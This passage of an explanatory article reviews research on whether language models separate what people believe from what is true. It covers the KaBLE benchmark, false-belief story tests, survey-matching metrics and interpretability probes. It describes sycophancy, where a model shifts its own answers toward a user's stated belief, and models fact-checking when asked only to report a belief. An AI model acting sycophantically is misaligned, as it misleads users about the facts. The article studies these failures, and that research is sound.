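# Can language models report who believes what, separately from what is true?

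## Two different questions about one claim

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people ask them both about the world (does this drug work?) and about what other people believe (do most doctors trust this drug?). The two answers can differ because a group may believe something false, and on many matters large groups disagree with no agreed way to find out who is right. The difference matters to social scientists, who have begun to use models in place of survey respondents, and to doctors and lawyers who work with an assistant and need it to keep a client's view separate from the facts. Researchers have therefore started to test whether models answer both kinds of question accurately, and whether the answer to one affects the answer to the other. Most published tests used models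 older than those in use in December 2026, so the results may not apply to newer ones.

### A false claim and a contested one

The claim that people use only 10 percent of their brains is false, but many people believe it. Live Science's *Busted! Most in US Believe Brain Disease Myths* explains that brain imaging shows people use the whole brain over a day, though not every part at once. *Dispelling the Myth*, a 2017 survey of American volunteers with at least some college education, found that 36 percent of the general public, 33 percent of educators and 14 percent of people who had taken many courses on the brain marked the claim true.

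Three questions about the claim that people use 10 percent of their brains have different right answers. The claim is false. About a third of American educators believe it, according to that survey. If someone has just told the assistant that she believes it and then asks what percentage she thinks people use, the correct reply is "10 percent".

The group's answer depends heavily on which group is asked and how the claim is worded. In a Harris poll covered by Live Science, 65 percent of more than 2,000 Americans agreed with a slightly different version of the claim, that people use only 10 percent of their brains "on a daily basis". Pesantez Aviles, Torres-Toukoumidis and colleagues (2026), in *Educational neuromyths in higher education*, found that 72.8 percent of 269 university teachers in Ecuador accepted that people use only a small part of the brain, though the sample was not random.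 The question "How many people believe this?" has no single right answer until the asker specifies a population, and preferably a date and wording.

Nobody can yet check the claim that artificial intelligence will have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, based on surveys in 2024, found that 56 percent of AI experts expected a positive impact and 15 percent a negative one, compared with 17 and 35 percent of US adults. Pew's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (2026) reports that when adults were asked in February 2026 about AI's impact on society, 16 percent said it would be positive, 40 percent negative and 31 percent equally positive and negative, while 13 percent were not sure.

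We can check a model's answer about what experts expect, just as we can check its answer about what educators think about brains, but we can't check its answer about whether the experts are right. The model may have no evidence of what the person asking believes, and sometimes the right reply is that the person hasn't said. Pew's 2026 survey found that 22 percent of men and 11 percent of women expected a positive impact on society, a real difference but a poor basis for guessing what a particular man or woman thinks. James Zou, a data scientist interviewed in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*, warned that a model that builds up a picture of its user could rely on stereotypes.

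### What an assertion commits a speaker to

An *assertion* is what a model says is true when someone asks it about the world and it answers in its own voice. A *belief report* is what a model says a named person or group believes, whether or not the belief is true. A *contested claim* is one on which informed people or large groups disagree and which no agreed check settles. A *second-order belief* is a belief about what other people believe, such as a teacher's guess that most parents accept the brain myth. (Second-order beliefs also have a use in finding the truth, through the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than people predicted.)

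In 1942 G. E. Moore pointed out that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" can be true, because it can rain without the speaker knowing, yet nobody can sensibly say it. The usual explanation is that anyone who asserts something implies that they believe it, so the second half of the sentence contradicts what the first half implies. The oddness disappears when the speaker describes someone else's belief or merely reads a sentence off a page.

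In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models distinguish vouching for a statement from merely saying it. They showed 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, a character named Robin saying sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". In one version Robin was sincere. In the other, a teacher had told Robin to read the first half aloud from a worksheet and add a comment. Reading aloud raised the share of "yes, that makes sense" answers by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and by 40 when they did not. For an ordinary sentence, the increases were 6 and 15 points respectively. So the models' judgements do depend on whether the speaker is vouching for the words.

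The Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 percent of their written reasoning, which suggests they were recalling a rule about a famous puzzle. Zheng and colleagues also asked the models what they themselves would say given various combinations of evidence and belief, and separately what a speaker of the odd sentence might believe. The two sets of answers were inconsistent. Success on a textbook example is therefore weak evidence that a model will distinguish its own claims from other people's beliefs in an ordinary conversation.

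A belief report also makes a factual claim, but the claim is about people. Someone who says that a third of educators accept the brain myth can be wrong about educators without having said anything about brains. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, makes a related distinction. It defines a sincere assertion as a genuine first-person claim that something is true, and it allows Claude to explain what a tarot card means without endorsing tarot, provided the context makes the framework clear. The user can still ask Claude directly whether it thinks tarot can predict anything. Persuasive essays and role play fall outside the honesty rules because both sides know that the words do not express Claude's own view. Belief reports are not exempt in this way, because they are sincere statements about what people think, and a survey can prove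 them wrong.

### What training teaches about truth and about belief

Developers usually build an assistant in two stages. They first train a *base model* only to predict text, so that it can continue a book, a news article or a forum thread from its opening. They then train it further to act as an assistant, which makes it a *post-trained model*. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes this second stage as refining one character, the Assistant, out of the many that the base model can already write. Developers supply dialogues between a user and the Assistant, then adjust the model to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and inaccurate or harmful ones less likely. The word "assertion" fits a post-trained model better than a base model, because a base model has no comparable voice of its own. If it is given half a forum post about the brain, it continues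 in the voice of whoever seems to be writing.

Learning who believes what helps a model predict text. Marks and colleagues use a short story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story well, a model has to track what Linda believes separately from what is true. A similar need arises in a forum argument about the myth that people use only 10 percent of their brains, because someone who believes the myth and a neurologist will write different next sentences.

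It is less obvious why prediction should teach a model which of them is right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the text used in this first stage carries no "true" or "false" labels. The model is trained on examples of fluent language and learns approximately how often different continuations occur. The myth and its refutation are both fluent, and a good predictor will produce each in the contexts where it tends to appear.

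Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, examined this by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once solved correctly and once with an error. The study measured the correct solution's share of the total probability a model gave to that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have written. A model that copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50 percent. With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) gave the correct solution 59 percent, while smaller models showed no preference for it. With errors that all followed one consistent false rule, the share was between 43.5 and 48.8 percent at every size, falling below half because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. Models did prefer the correct answer to one false rule of a different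 design, so making errors consistent did not always remove the preference.

These models are tiny and the subject is arithmetic and algebra, so applying the result to public opinion is a big extrapolation. Still, the brain myth looks more like a consistent rule than a random error, because its believers all give the same number.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) gives an argument on the other side. It describes an artificial world in which every subject has one true attribute and a small fraction of the examples are false. The argument depends on the assumption that if the first statement in an example is false, the second is unreliable too. A model that detects early whether an example is truthful can then predict the rest of it better, so training on prediction alone rewards the model for keeping track of truth.

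How far this carries over depends partly on whether real errors cluster in the same way. Evidence from surveys of brain myths is mixed. In *Dispelling the Myth*, people who believed the 10 percent claim also tended to believe six other myths, including that classical music improves children's reasoning. A predictor could exploit that sort of pattern. But Pesantez Aviles and colleagues found that teachers who accepted more true statements about learning also accepted slightly more myths (a correlation of 0.25). A model that sorted writers into reliable and unreliable would often be wrong about people like these. The false statements in the artificial world were also random, and when errors were random, Krestnikov's largest model in the main test did learn some preference for the truth.

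Assistant training does reward accuracy, so it could change this. If the base model has learned some signal of truth, training can teach the Assistant to base its assertions on that signal. If not, the training examples can at least teach it to reject particular myths. Neither result shows that the model can report beliefs accurately. A model that has learned to correct the 10 percent claim whenever it appears may keep correcting it when the user only wants to know who believes it.

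### Scoring a belief report

When a story has a single believer, researchers can write the right answer into it. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) uses short passages that state, in random order, an object's real color and the different color a character believes it to be. A model should give the believed color when asked about the character's belief and the real color when asked about the object. The same method works for second-order beliefs. Suppose Ben wrongly thinks an object is blue and a second character knows that it is red. If asked what the second character thinks Ben believes, a model should answer "blue". Answering "red" would show that it had replaced the belief with the truth.

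For a group, the standard is usually a survey. The survey gives an *opinion distribution*, the share of the group that chose each answer. Researchers get a corresponding distribution from the model either by asking for the shares directly (estimation) or by having it answer many times as a member of the group and counting the answers (emulation). They then measure how far apart the two distributions are. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) uses two common measures.

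*Total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, ½ Σ |H(i) − M(i)|, where H(i) is the share of people who chose answer i and M(i) is the model's figure for that share. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no answer in common. *Wasserstein distance* applies when the answers have an order, such as "a great deal" down to "none at all", and measures how far the misplaced share would have to move. It is the sum of the absolute values of the running totals of H(i) − M(i), from the first answer to the second-to-last.

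Suppose a survey finds 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent across four ordered answers, and a model reports 50, 30, 15 and 5.

| Answer | Survey | Model | Model minus survey | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

The absolute differences add up to 0.20, so the total variation distance is 0.10. The running totals add up to 0.25, which is the Wasserstein distance when neighboring answers are one step apart. A model that reported 50, 20, 20 and 10 would also have a total variation distance of 0.10, but its Wasserstein distance would be only 0.10, because it misplaces a tenth of the public by just one step.

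Both numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. A uniform guess of 25 percent for each answer requires no information about the group, and its errors against this survey are 0.20 and 0.50. The model in the example halves both. If the survey had found 28, 26, 24 and 22 percent, the uniform guess would have had a total variation distance of only 0.04, so a model could score very well without any information about the group.

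This happens in practice. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, without naming any country, to write out percentages for the answers to World Values Survey questions. They then compared these percentages with the real answers from 66 countries and regions. Mongolia was the second-closest match, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' real answers were spread almost evenly across the options, and the percentages that models write out tend to be more even than real opinion.

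Grief-Albert and colleagues compare the models with a uniform guess, which gives every answer the same share. Over 59 questions on economic issues, put to Americans as a whole and to six groups, the uniform guess averaged a total variation distance of 0.271 and a Wasserstein distance of 0.582, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6, asked directly for the share of people giving each answer, scored 0.142 and 0.267. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, scored 0.285 and 0.603, slightly worse than the uniform guess. The uniform guess's total variation distance also varied by group, from 0.343 for very liberal respondents to 0.235 for very conservative ones, so a model scoring 0.25 would be more accurate than the uniform guess for the first group and less accurate for the second.

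A survey is also a less perfect answer key than a story. The people in this one answered in September 2019, but the models' training text ran into 2024 or 2025, so a model that correctly described the public of 2024 could score lower. Some replies don't fit the measures. "Not sure" has no natural place on a scale from positive to negative, and Grief-Albert and colleagues dropped refusals and rescaled the remaining shares before making any comparisons.

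### Two directions of leakage

A model can fail at these tasks because it knows too little about a group. The more interesting failures occur when its answer to one question distorts its answer to the other.

One kind of error occurs when the truth of a claim influences a model's report of who believes it. Zou gives a hypothetical example in which he tells ChatGPT that he believes people use only 10 percent of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. According to Zou, the model will not acknowledge his belief, but will ask for more context and explain that the idea is a myth. Such a reply would be correct about the brain but would not answer the question. Zou's team tested 24 models, including GPT-4o, on a larger set of such questions called KaBLE. A model could make the same error about a group, for example by estimating that almost no educators believe the myth because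 they ought to know better. When a claim is contested and has no settled answer, the model's own usual answer can similarly bias its estimate of what experts or voters think toward that answer.

In the other direction, the belief a model attributes to someone affects what the model itself asserts. For example, a user says that people use 10 percent of their brains and asks whether it is true, and the model agrees or answers vaguely. When the belief is the user's own, this is a form of *sycophancy*, which means shifting an answer toward what the user seems to believe or want. The same error can happen with other people's beliefs, for instance if a model describes a party's view of AI and then gives that view as its own.

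The cleanest test for either leak is to change one thing and hold the other constant. In a story about colors, a researcher can change the real color and check that the reported belief stays the same, or change the believed color and check that the answer about reality stays the same. Researchers can't change what a third of American educators think, so with real groups they have to look at whether a model's errors lean toward the truth, toward its own opinion, or toward neither.

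## Tests with one named believer

The simplest way to control what a speaker believes is to state the belief in the prompt. A researcher can write "I believe that" in front of a true claim and then in front of a false one, and ask the model each time whether the speaker believes the claim. The correct answer is yes in both cases. If the model gets the false ones wrong more often, the truth of the claim is affecting its answers about belief.

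### The KaBLE questions

KaBLE, short for Knowledge and Belief Evaluation, is a set of 13,000 questions built largely on this idea. It puts 1,000 statements, half of them true and half false, into 13 kinds of question. One true statement is that people in the United States communicate in more than 350 languages. In one of the false ones, Pope Urban III calls the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. (The pope was Urban II and the rulers were Muslim.) With p standing for the statement, three of the 13 kinds look like this:

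| The prompt states | The question | Right answer if p is false |
|---|---|---|
| I believe that p. | Is it true that p? | No |
| I believe that p. | Do I believe that p? | Yes |
| Mary believes that p. | Does Mary believe that p? | Yes |

The model chooses between "yes", "no" and "undeterminable". It answers the question in the top row with an assertion and the other two with belief reports. Some of the remaining tasks concern knowledge, including what one person knows about another's knowledge ("James knows that Mary knows that p"). The knowledge tasks raise a separate difficulty, because nobody can know something false.

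The preprint *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 15 models. On false beliefs, their average accuracy was 54.4 percent when the believer was the speaker ("I believe") and 80.7 percent when the believer was James or Mary.

The journal version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, came out in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 and covers 24 models. GPT-4o confirmed 98.2 percent of the true first-person beliefs but only 64.4 percent of the false ones, the same figures as in the preprint. DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, confirmed over 90 percent of the true beliefs but only 14.4 percent of the false ones.

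Nature Asia's press release of the same title (2025) splits the 24 models by whether they came out before GPT-4o's release in May 2024. The newer models did only slightly better on first-person beliefs. They were on average 34.3 percent less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, compared with 38.6 percent for the older models. The improvement was much larger when the believer was someone else, where accuracy fell by 1.6 percent in the newer models and 15.5 percent in the older ones.

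When asked only whether a false statement was true, the newer models answered correctly 91.5 percent of the time, so ignorance of the facts does not explain the first-person failures. Recognizing that a claim was false seems to have interfered with acknowledging that the user believed it. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a management scientist who commented on the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT*, described the error as a "premature fact check". He wants a system to register what he believes before it checks whether he is right.

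### A missing ability or a misread question

A model that answers "no" to "Do I believe that p?" may be unable to separate a belief from the facts, or it may have read the question as "Is p true?" and answered that correctly. The third-person results suggest a misreading, because confirming Mary's false belief requires the same separation, and the newer models did this almost as well as they confirmed her true beliefs.

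Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested the misreading directly in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*. They took KaBLE's 1,000 "Do I believe" items and replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions, such as "suppose", "vaguely remember" and "am 80% confident", and always repeated the expression in the question. They ran all 18 versions on ten open-weight models (ones anyone can download) from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families.

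The gap in accuracy between true and false claims depended heavily on the expression. Averaged over the ten models, accuracy was higher on true claims by 28 points for "believe", 49 for "am certain" and 50 for "vaguely remember". For "seriously doubt", it was 14 points higher on false claims.

A model would produce that reversal if it misread the question and answered whether the speaker's attitude is justified instead of whether the speaker has it. Someone who believes a false claim is wrong, so the model would incorrectly answer "no". Someone who doubts a false claim is right, so the model would answer "yes", which is correct only by coincidence. The same misreading would lead to wrong answers on doubts about true claims, and the models got only 54.4 percent of those right.

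In the five largest models, accuracy stayed at 73 percent or above at every stated confidence level from "0% confident" to "80% confident", whether or not the claim was true. At "100% confident", accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points, depending on the model, while accuracy on true claims hardly changed. Perhaps the models process a claim of complete certainty as an assertion about the world and check whether it is true. But "vaguely remember" produced an equally large gap between true and false claims, so the strength of the speaker's conviction can't fully explain the effect.

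The models' written reasoning shows them misreading the question. Given the crusade item with the verb "suppose", Gemma 3 12B began, "The question asks if the statement within it is true." It then corrected the pope and religion named in the item and answered "no". Nguyen and Salim had another model sort 9,000 such pieces of reasoning by main strategy, and checked a sample by hand. About 43 percent mainly fact-checked the claim. When the claim was false, answers based on fact-checking were right 25.1 percent of the time, compared with 75.8 percent for the rest.

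This is only a correlation, because some prompts might both provoke fact-checking and be harder for other reasons. So Nguyen and Salim added one sentence to the prompt that required, allowed or forbade fact-checking. The sentence that forbade it told the model that its job was to answer the question about the user's stated belief. Accuracy on false claims, in percent and averaged over the ten models, came out as follows:

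| Expression | No added sentence | Fact-check required | Fact-check allowed | Fact-check forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| believe, think, suppose, am certain (average) | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| vaguely remember | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| am 80% confident | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | 81.5 |
| seriously doubt | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 80.6 |

Adding one sentence to the prompt can't give a model an ability it lacks, so most of the failure on these items must come from how the models interpret the question. The differences between models also look more like habit than inability. With plain "believe" and no added sentence, Gemma 3 27B confirmed 97 percent of false beliefs and the smaller Gemma 3 4B confirmed 79 percent. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, a larger and newer model, confirmed 33 percent, which rose to 96 percent when the prompt forbade fact-checking. The smallest Llama model more likely lacks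 the ability. It confirmed only 41 percent of *true* beliefs, and only 66 percent of false ones even with the added sentence.

One weakness of this evidence is that the right answer to every item is "yes", so anything that makes a model more willing to say yes will raise its score. Nguyen and Salim moved "yes" to different positions among the options and the improvement remained, which rules out a preference for option (A) but not a preference for the word. A stronger test would include items where the right answer is "no", and they suggest one for future work: "I believe X. Do I not believe X?" They also tested no closed models, so their results don't show whether the same sentence would have improved GPT-4o's score.

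### Whether "Do I believe that p?" is a fair question

People who have just said that they believe something rarely ask whether they believe it, so a listener who assumes the question has a purpose will probably take it to mean "Am I right?" "Does Mary believe that p?" is an ordinary question about a text and doesn't need to be reinterpreted. The difference between the first-person and third-person results could therefore be due to the strangeness of the first-person question, and have little to do with how models represent their users.

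However, the prompt is plainly a test. The version that Nguyen and Salim adapted from KaBLE instructs the model to review the information carefully and choose the most accurate option, and "no" is not accurate on any literal reading. The models also connect what a speaker says with what the speaker believes, as the item requires. When Zheng and colleagues asked models what they would say if their evidence supported a claim but they did not believe it, the models denied the claim, treating speech as following belief. The KaBLE item requires the reverse inference, from speech to belief.

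The item is a fair test of whether a model answers the question it was asked. It is less fair for judging whether the model can represent a false belief at all. The error would matter in practice even if its cause were trivial. Nguyen and Salim mention note-taking, brainstorming and emotional support as uses in which an assistant might correct a statement that the user only wanted it to keep track of. This error is also the reverse of sycophancy, since the model overrides the user when it should record what the user said.

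A more natural test would have the user mention a false belief early in a conversation and later ask the model to summarize her views. James Zou's question about the brain in Stanford's interview comes closer, because it is hard to read as "Is it true?", but the KaBLE scores come from yes-or-no questions. Nguyen and Salim tested only single messages, so their results leave open how models do in longer conversations.

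### Stories in which a character misses a change

KaBLE states the belief outright. Psychologists have long used a harder task, in which the reader has to work out the belief from what a character saw. In the early 1980s, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children about Maxi, who helps put chocolate in a blue cupboard and leaves for the playground. While he is out, his mother moves the chocolate to a green cupboard. The children were asked where Maxi would look for it. A child who picks the green cupboard has given the chocolate's real location instead of where Maxi believes it is. No child of three or four pointed to the blue cupboard, but 57 percent of those between four and six did, and 86 percent of those between six and nine.

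In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave 41 open-weight models stories of this type. In one of them, David stores wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. Marta moves the wine to the fridge while he is gone. David comes back, and the passage ends "David thinks the wine is in the". The researchers compared the probability that each model gave to "garage" as the next word with the probability it gave to "fridge".

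Fourteen of the 41 models gave reliably different probabilities depending on whether the character had seen the move, always in the right direction. The models picked the correct place in 56.4 percent of the passages on average, where guessing would give 50 percent. The best model, a 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, got 74.5 percent right, and people who read the same passages got about 82.7 percent. Accuracy rose by about 8 points for every tenfold increase in model size. The models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families, and many were small. Trott and colleagues left out closed models because nobody outside the companies can check what those models were trained on.

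Results like these have been in dispute since 2023. According to early reports, GPT models did about as well as children or adults on such stories. Critics replied that the models might only be recognizing a famous plot. A model that has learned that the person who left the room always looks in the old place can answer correctly without working out what anyone believes. Tomer Ullman (2023) and Natalie Shapira and colleagues (2024) made small changes to the wording and found that models then failed questions they had answered correctly before.

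The stories that Trott and colleagues used partly address this objection. They wrote 16 versions of each of 12 plots, for a total of 192 passages. In half of the passages, the character sees the object move, so the old place is the wrong answer. Every passage mentions both places twice, in varying order, so a model that always chose the place mentioned first, or last, would be right only half the time. The plots were also new. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, searched the training data of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 for the stories and did not find them. A model that scores well above half on this set must be using some information about who saw what.

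### The effect of the word "thinks"

The same balanced set also revealed a shortcut. Half of the passages end with a statement of belief ("John thinks the wine is in the"), and the other half end with an action ("John goes to get the wine from the"). The right answer is the same either way. Kouwenhoven and colleagues ran 17 open-weight models on the set and found that this choice of ending changed the answers a great deal. The figures below are the percentages that OLMo 2 base models of four sizes got right at the end of their main training on text:

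| Model size (parameters) | Missed the move, "goes to get" | Missed the move, "thinks" | Saw the move, "goes to get" | Saw the move, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25 | 29 | 77 | 75 |
| 7 billion | 4 | 56 | 100 | 69 |
| 13 billion | 54 | 94 | 90 | 19 |
| 32 billion | 83 | 98 | 75 | 35 |

The 13-billion-parameter model had apparently learned that a person who "thinks" something is probably wrong. With the word "thinks" in the question, it scored 94 percent when the character had missed the move, but it still picked the old place about four times in five when the character had watched. Testing only characters who missed the move would have suggested that the model understood false beliefs.

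It makes sense that models would learn this from text, because English speakers tend to say "Alex knows" when they believe the claim and "Alex thinks" when they are unsure or disagree. People show the same bias. Trott and colleagues found that "thinks" shifted human answers about as much as it shifted a typical model's. But whether the character had seen the move affected people more than it affected any of the 41 models.

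This error runs in a different direction from the one in KaBLE, where models' reports of a belief shift toward the truth. Here the character's belief is true, and the model reports a false one. If models make the same error about groups, they might exaggerate how often the public is mistaken simply because the question asked what people "think". Neither study tested groups, so this is a guess, but it is a reason to check whether a model's errors about a population change when the question uses a different verb.

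Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that further training to follow instructions weakened the bias, while further training to reason before answering strengthened it. DeepSeek R1's low score on KaBLE and the poor results of fact-checking chains of reasoning fit the second finding. Zou said he was surprised that models designed for reasoning still had trouble telling beliefs from facts. More reasoning gives a model more opportunity to apply whatever rule it has learned, even if the rule is wrong.

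### Newer models and harder tests

GPT-5 did much better on a related test. Adults who know where an object is tend to overestimate how likely an uninformed character is to look there, an error psychologists call the curse of knowledge. A 2026 study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* tested five OpenAI models with a story designed to measure this error. Each model had to estimate the probability that the character would look in each container. At all three levels of reasoning effort, GPT-5 gave close to 100 percent to the container where the character believed the object was and none to the true location. GPT-4o was erratic, giving the believed container only 43 percent when the story did not state the object's new location and about 77 percent when it did, which is the opposite of the human bias.

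So at least one model from 2025 shows no sign that the truth affects its reports of what a character believes in a simple story. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, made the task harder by having models produce the beliefs. The model received a goal, for example that Liam should believe Ava is in the break room, and had to move people and objects between rooms so that Liam saw only what would lead him to that belief. Each goal also had a question-and-answer version, where the model read a story and had to say both where a character believed something was and where it really was. It passed only if every answer was right.

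GPT-5 achieved about 80 percent of the goals and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, who had first passed two easy practice tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro formed a middle group, and two older Claude Haiku models came last. Sonnet 4.5's odds of creating a false belief were about an eighth of its odds of answering the matching questions correctly, so answering questions about beliefs correctly did not guarantee that it could use those answers. GPT-5 did about equally well at both. But its success varied more than people's did when Slater and colleagues changed the setting of the same tasks, for example from a hotel to a military base. The old objection about small changes is weaker for GPT-5 but still applies.

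In broader tests, the remaining difficulty comes one step earlier, in working out what each character could have seen or heard. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on more than 8,000 multiple-choice items of 46 types. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max scored above 80 percent overall. On most questions of the types used in earlier benchmarks, average accuracy across the models was 90 to 100 percent. Scores were substantially lower on false second-order beliefs, and the median score was only about 20 percent on questions about what another person perceives from a different position.

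Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026), in *OmniToM*, examined which beliefs models attribute to characters, because a model can answer a question correctly while getting some of those beliefs wrong. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box, yet also attribute to Bob the belief that Alice thinks the ball is in the basket. Bob didn't see the move, so he has no reason to believe that. To catch such errors, Bawatneh and colleagues had models list the beliefs of every character in 895 short stories. In a separate task, models labeled each belief in a prepared list by features such as whether it was true and who had access to the information.

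Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 80.7 percent of the ordinary questions about these stories correctly. Its lists of beliefs scored 61.6 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes missing and invented beliefs. In the labeling task, all ten models did poorly at identifying who had access to the information, scoring between 56 and 75 percent. GPT-5 scored 67 percent on this and 83 percent on judging whether a belief was true. Sometimes a model answered every question about a story correctly but still described a character as knowing about an event that happened in their absence.

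Part of the shortfall in the list scores is probably disagreement over which beliefs are worth listing, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists and its lists had scored only 72.9 against human ones on a sample of 21 stories. The scores also depend on which model does the matching. When Bawatneh and colleagues used a different one, scores rose by 14 to 19 points, although the ranking of the models stayed much the same. The models' trouble with access to information is better supported, because it also appears in the labeling task, which needs no matching.

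These tests include no models from the leading American companies released after 2025. Stronger models released since then probably handle the simple story at least as well as GPT-5, which was nearly perfect on it. GPT-5's result is weaker evidence about first-person beliefs, because GPT-4o did well on KaBLE's true beliefs but failed on a third of the false ones, and Qwen 3.5 had a large gap in 2026.

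### When nobody has stated the belief

In all of these tests, the text supplies the belief or everything needed to work it out. KaBLE's prompts state what Mary believes. The wine story describes what David saw, and he has no other source of information. A real teacher has read, heard and forgotten things that no prompt lists, so a model asked whether she believes the 10 percent myth has to rely on what it learned in training about her or about people like her. Often it should answer that it can't tell. On KaBLE's "Do I believe that p?" items, that answer is always wrong, so they can't reward a model for giving it when it lacks evidence about someone.

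The claims are also uncontroversial. A historian can check who called the First Crusade, and the narrator says where the wine is. The items therefore can't show whether a model's own opinion affects how it reports someone else's view of a contested claim, such as whether artificial intelligence will be good for the country. A model could also correctly report every false belief that James and Mary hold and still badly underestimate how many educators accept the brain myth.

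## Evidence from inside the models

A correct answer about a character's belief doesn't show how the model arrived at it. Suppose a passage says that a cup is red but Anna believes it is blue. A model might store real colors in one place and believed colors in another, or it might store both in the same way and work out which one to give only when asked. Its answers could be identical in either case, so researchers have examined the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. Outside researchers can do this only with open-weight models, and many of the models they have studied are small.

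### Probes and swaps

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every word (4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B), and the next layer works from those lists. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of the numbers in one list, used to predict a fact about the text. To fit a probe, a researcher collects the lists for many passages, labels each passage (for example, by whether a character believes a statement), and chooses weights that make the sum high for one label and low for the other. If the probe also works on new passages, the model's internal state contains the information.

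The model may still not use that information when it answers. An *interchange intervention* tests whether it does. The researcher runs the model on two passages, copies part of the internal state from one run into the other, and lets that run continue. If the answer changes as the researcher would expect from the copied part, it depends on that part of the state.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used probes to look for representations of characters' beliefs in Mistral-7B-Instruct. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The model then read a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". The researchers trained probes on each attention head, a component that moves information between words, to predict whether the statement was true and, separately,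 whether Noor believed it. Many heads carried information about the statement's truth, but most carried none about Noor's belief. Probes on a group of heads in the middle layers did predict her belief, with more than 80 percent accuracy.

They then pushed the states of the most informative heads in the direction that the probes associated with "the character believes this and it is false". Mistral's accuracy rose from 33 to 66 percent when the character had a false belief and fell from 95 to 85 percent when the belief was true. Pushing in random directions changed almost nothing. In a second model, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47 to 74 percent, but the share of stories it got right in both the true-belief and false-belief versions only rose from 37 to 38 percent. The push seems mainly to have made this model favor one kind of answer, whatever the character had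 seen.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses interchange interventions to trace how models, mainly Llama-3-70B-Instruct, get from a story to an answer. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes hers contains. For a long stretch of layers, the model carries only a marker for the drink's position, roughly "the second drink mentioned", to the end of the question, rather than the word "coffee". It then uses the marker to look back at the story and fetch the word. Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback.

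Their best evidence comes from copying the model's internal state from one story into another, which can produce an answer that is correct in neither. They wrote a second story with the characters in reverse order and new drinks, so that the right answer, "tea", was now the first drink mentioned. When they copied the internal state at the final word from this story into the original, using layers after 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 test cases. When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the original story. The state copied from those layers must therefore have held the drink's position and not yet the drink itself.

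Another lookback handles what characters can see. If the story says Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model uses that sentence to bring information about Carla into its answer about Bob, though exactly what it retrieves is less clear. Prakash and colleagues ran these experiments only on stories where the model had answered correctly, so the results explain how it succeeds but give little evidence about why models fail.

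### One slot for the color, a separate switch for the question

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (July 2026), Oliver Steele, Jiangtao Wen and Yuxing Han studied what happens when a belief conflicts with the truth. They tested versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, mainly on passages of the form "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red". The model then completed "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or simply "The cup is". Base models tended to repeat the last color they had read, so the researchers first gave them a few worked examples, worded differently from the test.

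The researchers first looked for the color in the model's internal state. A computer search found a small slice of it that controls the answer. When they copied this slice from a passage where the answer was "red" into one where it was "blue", the model answered "red".

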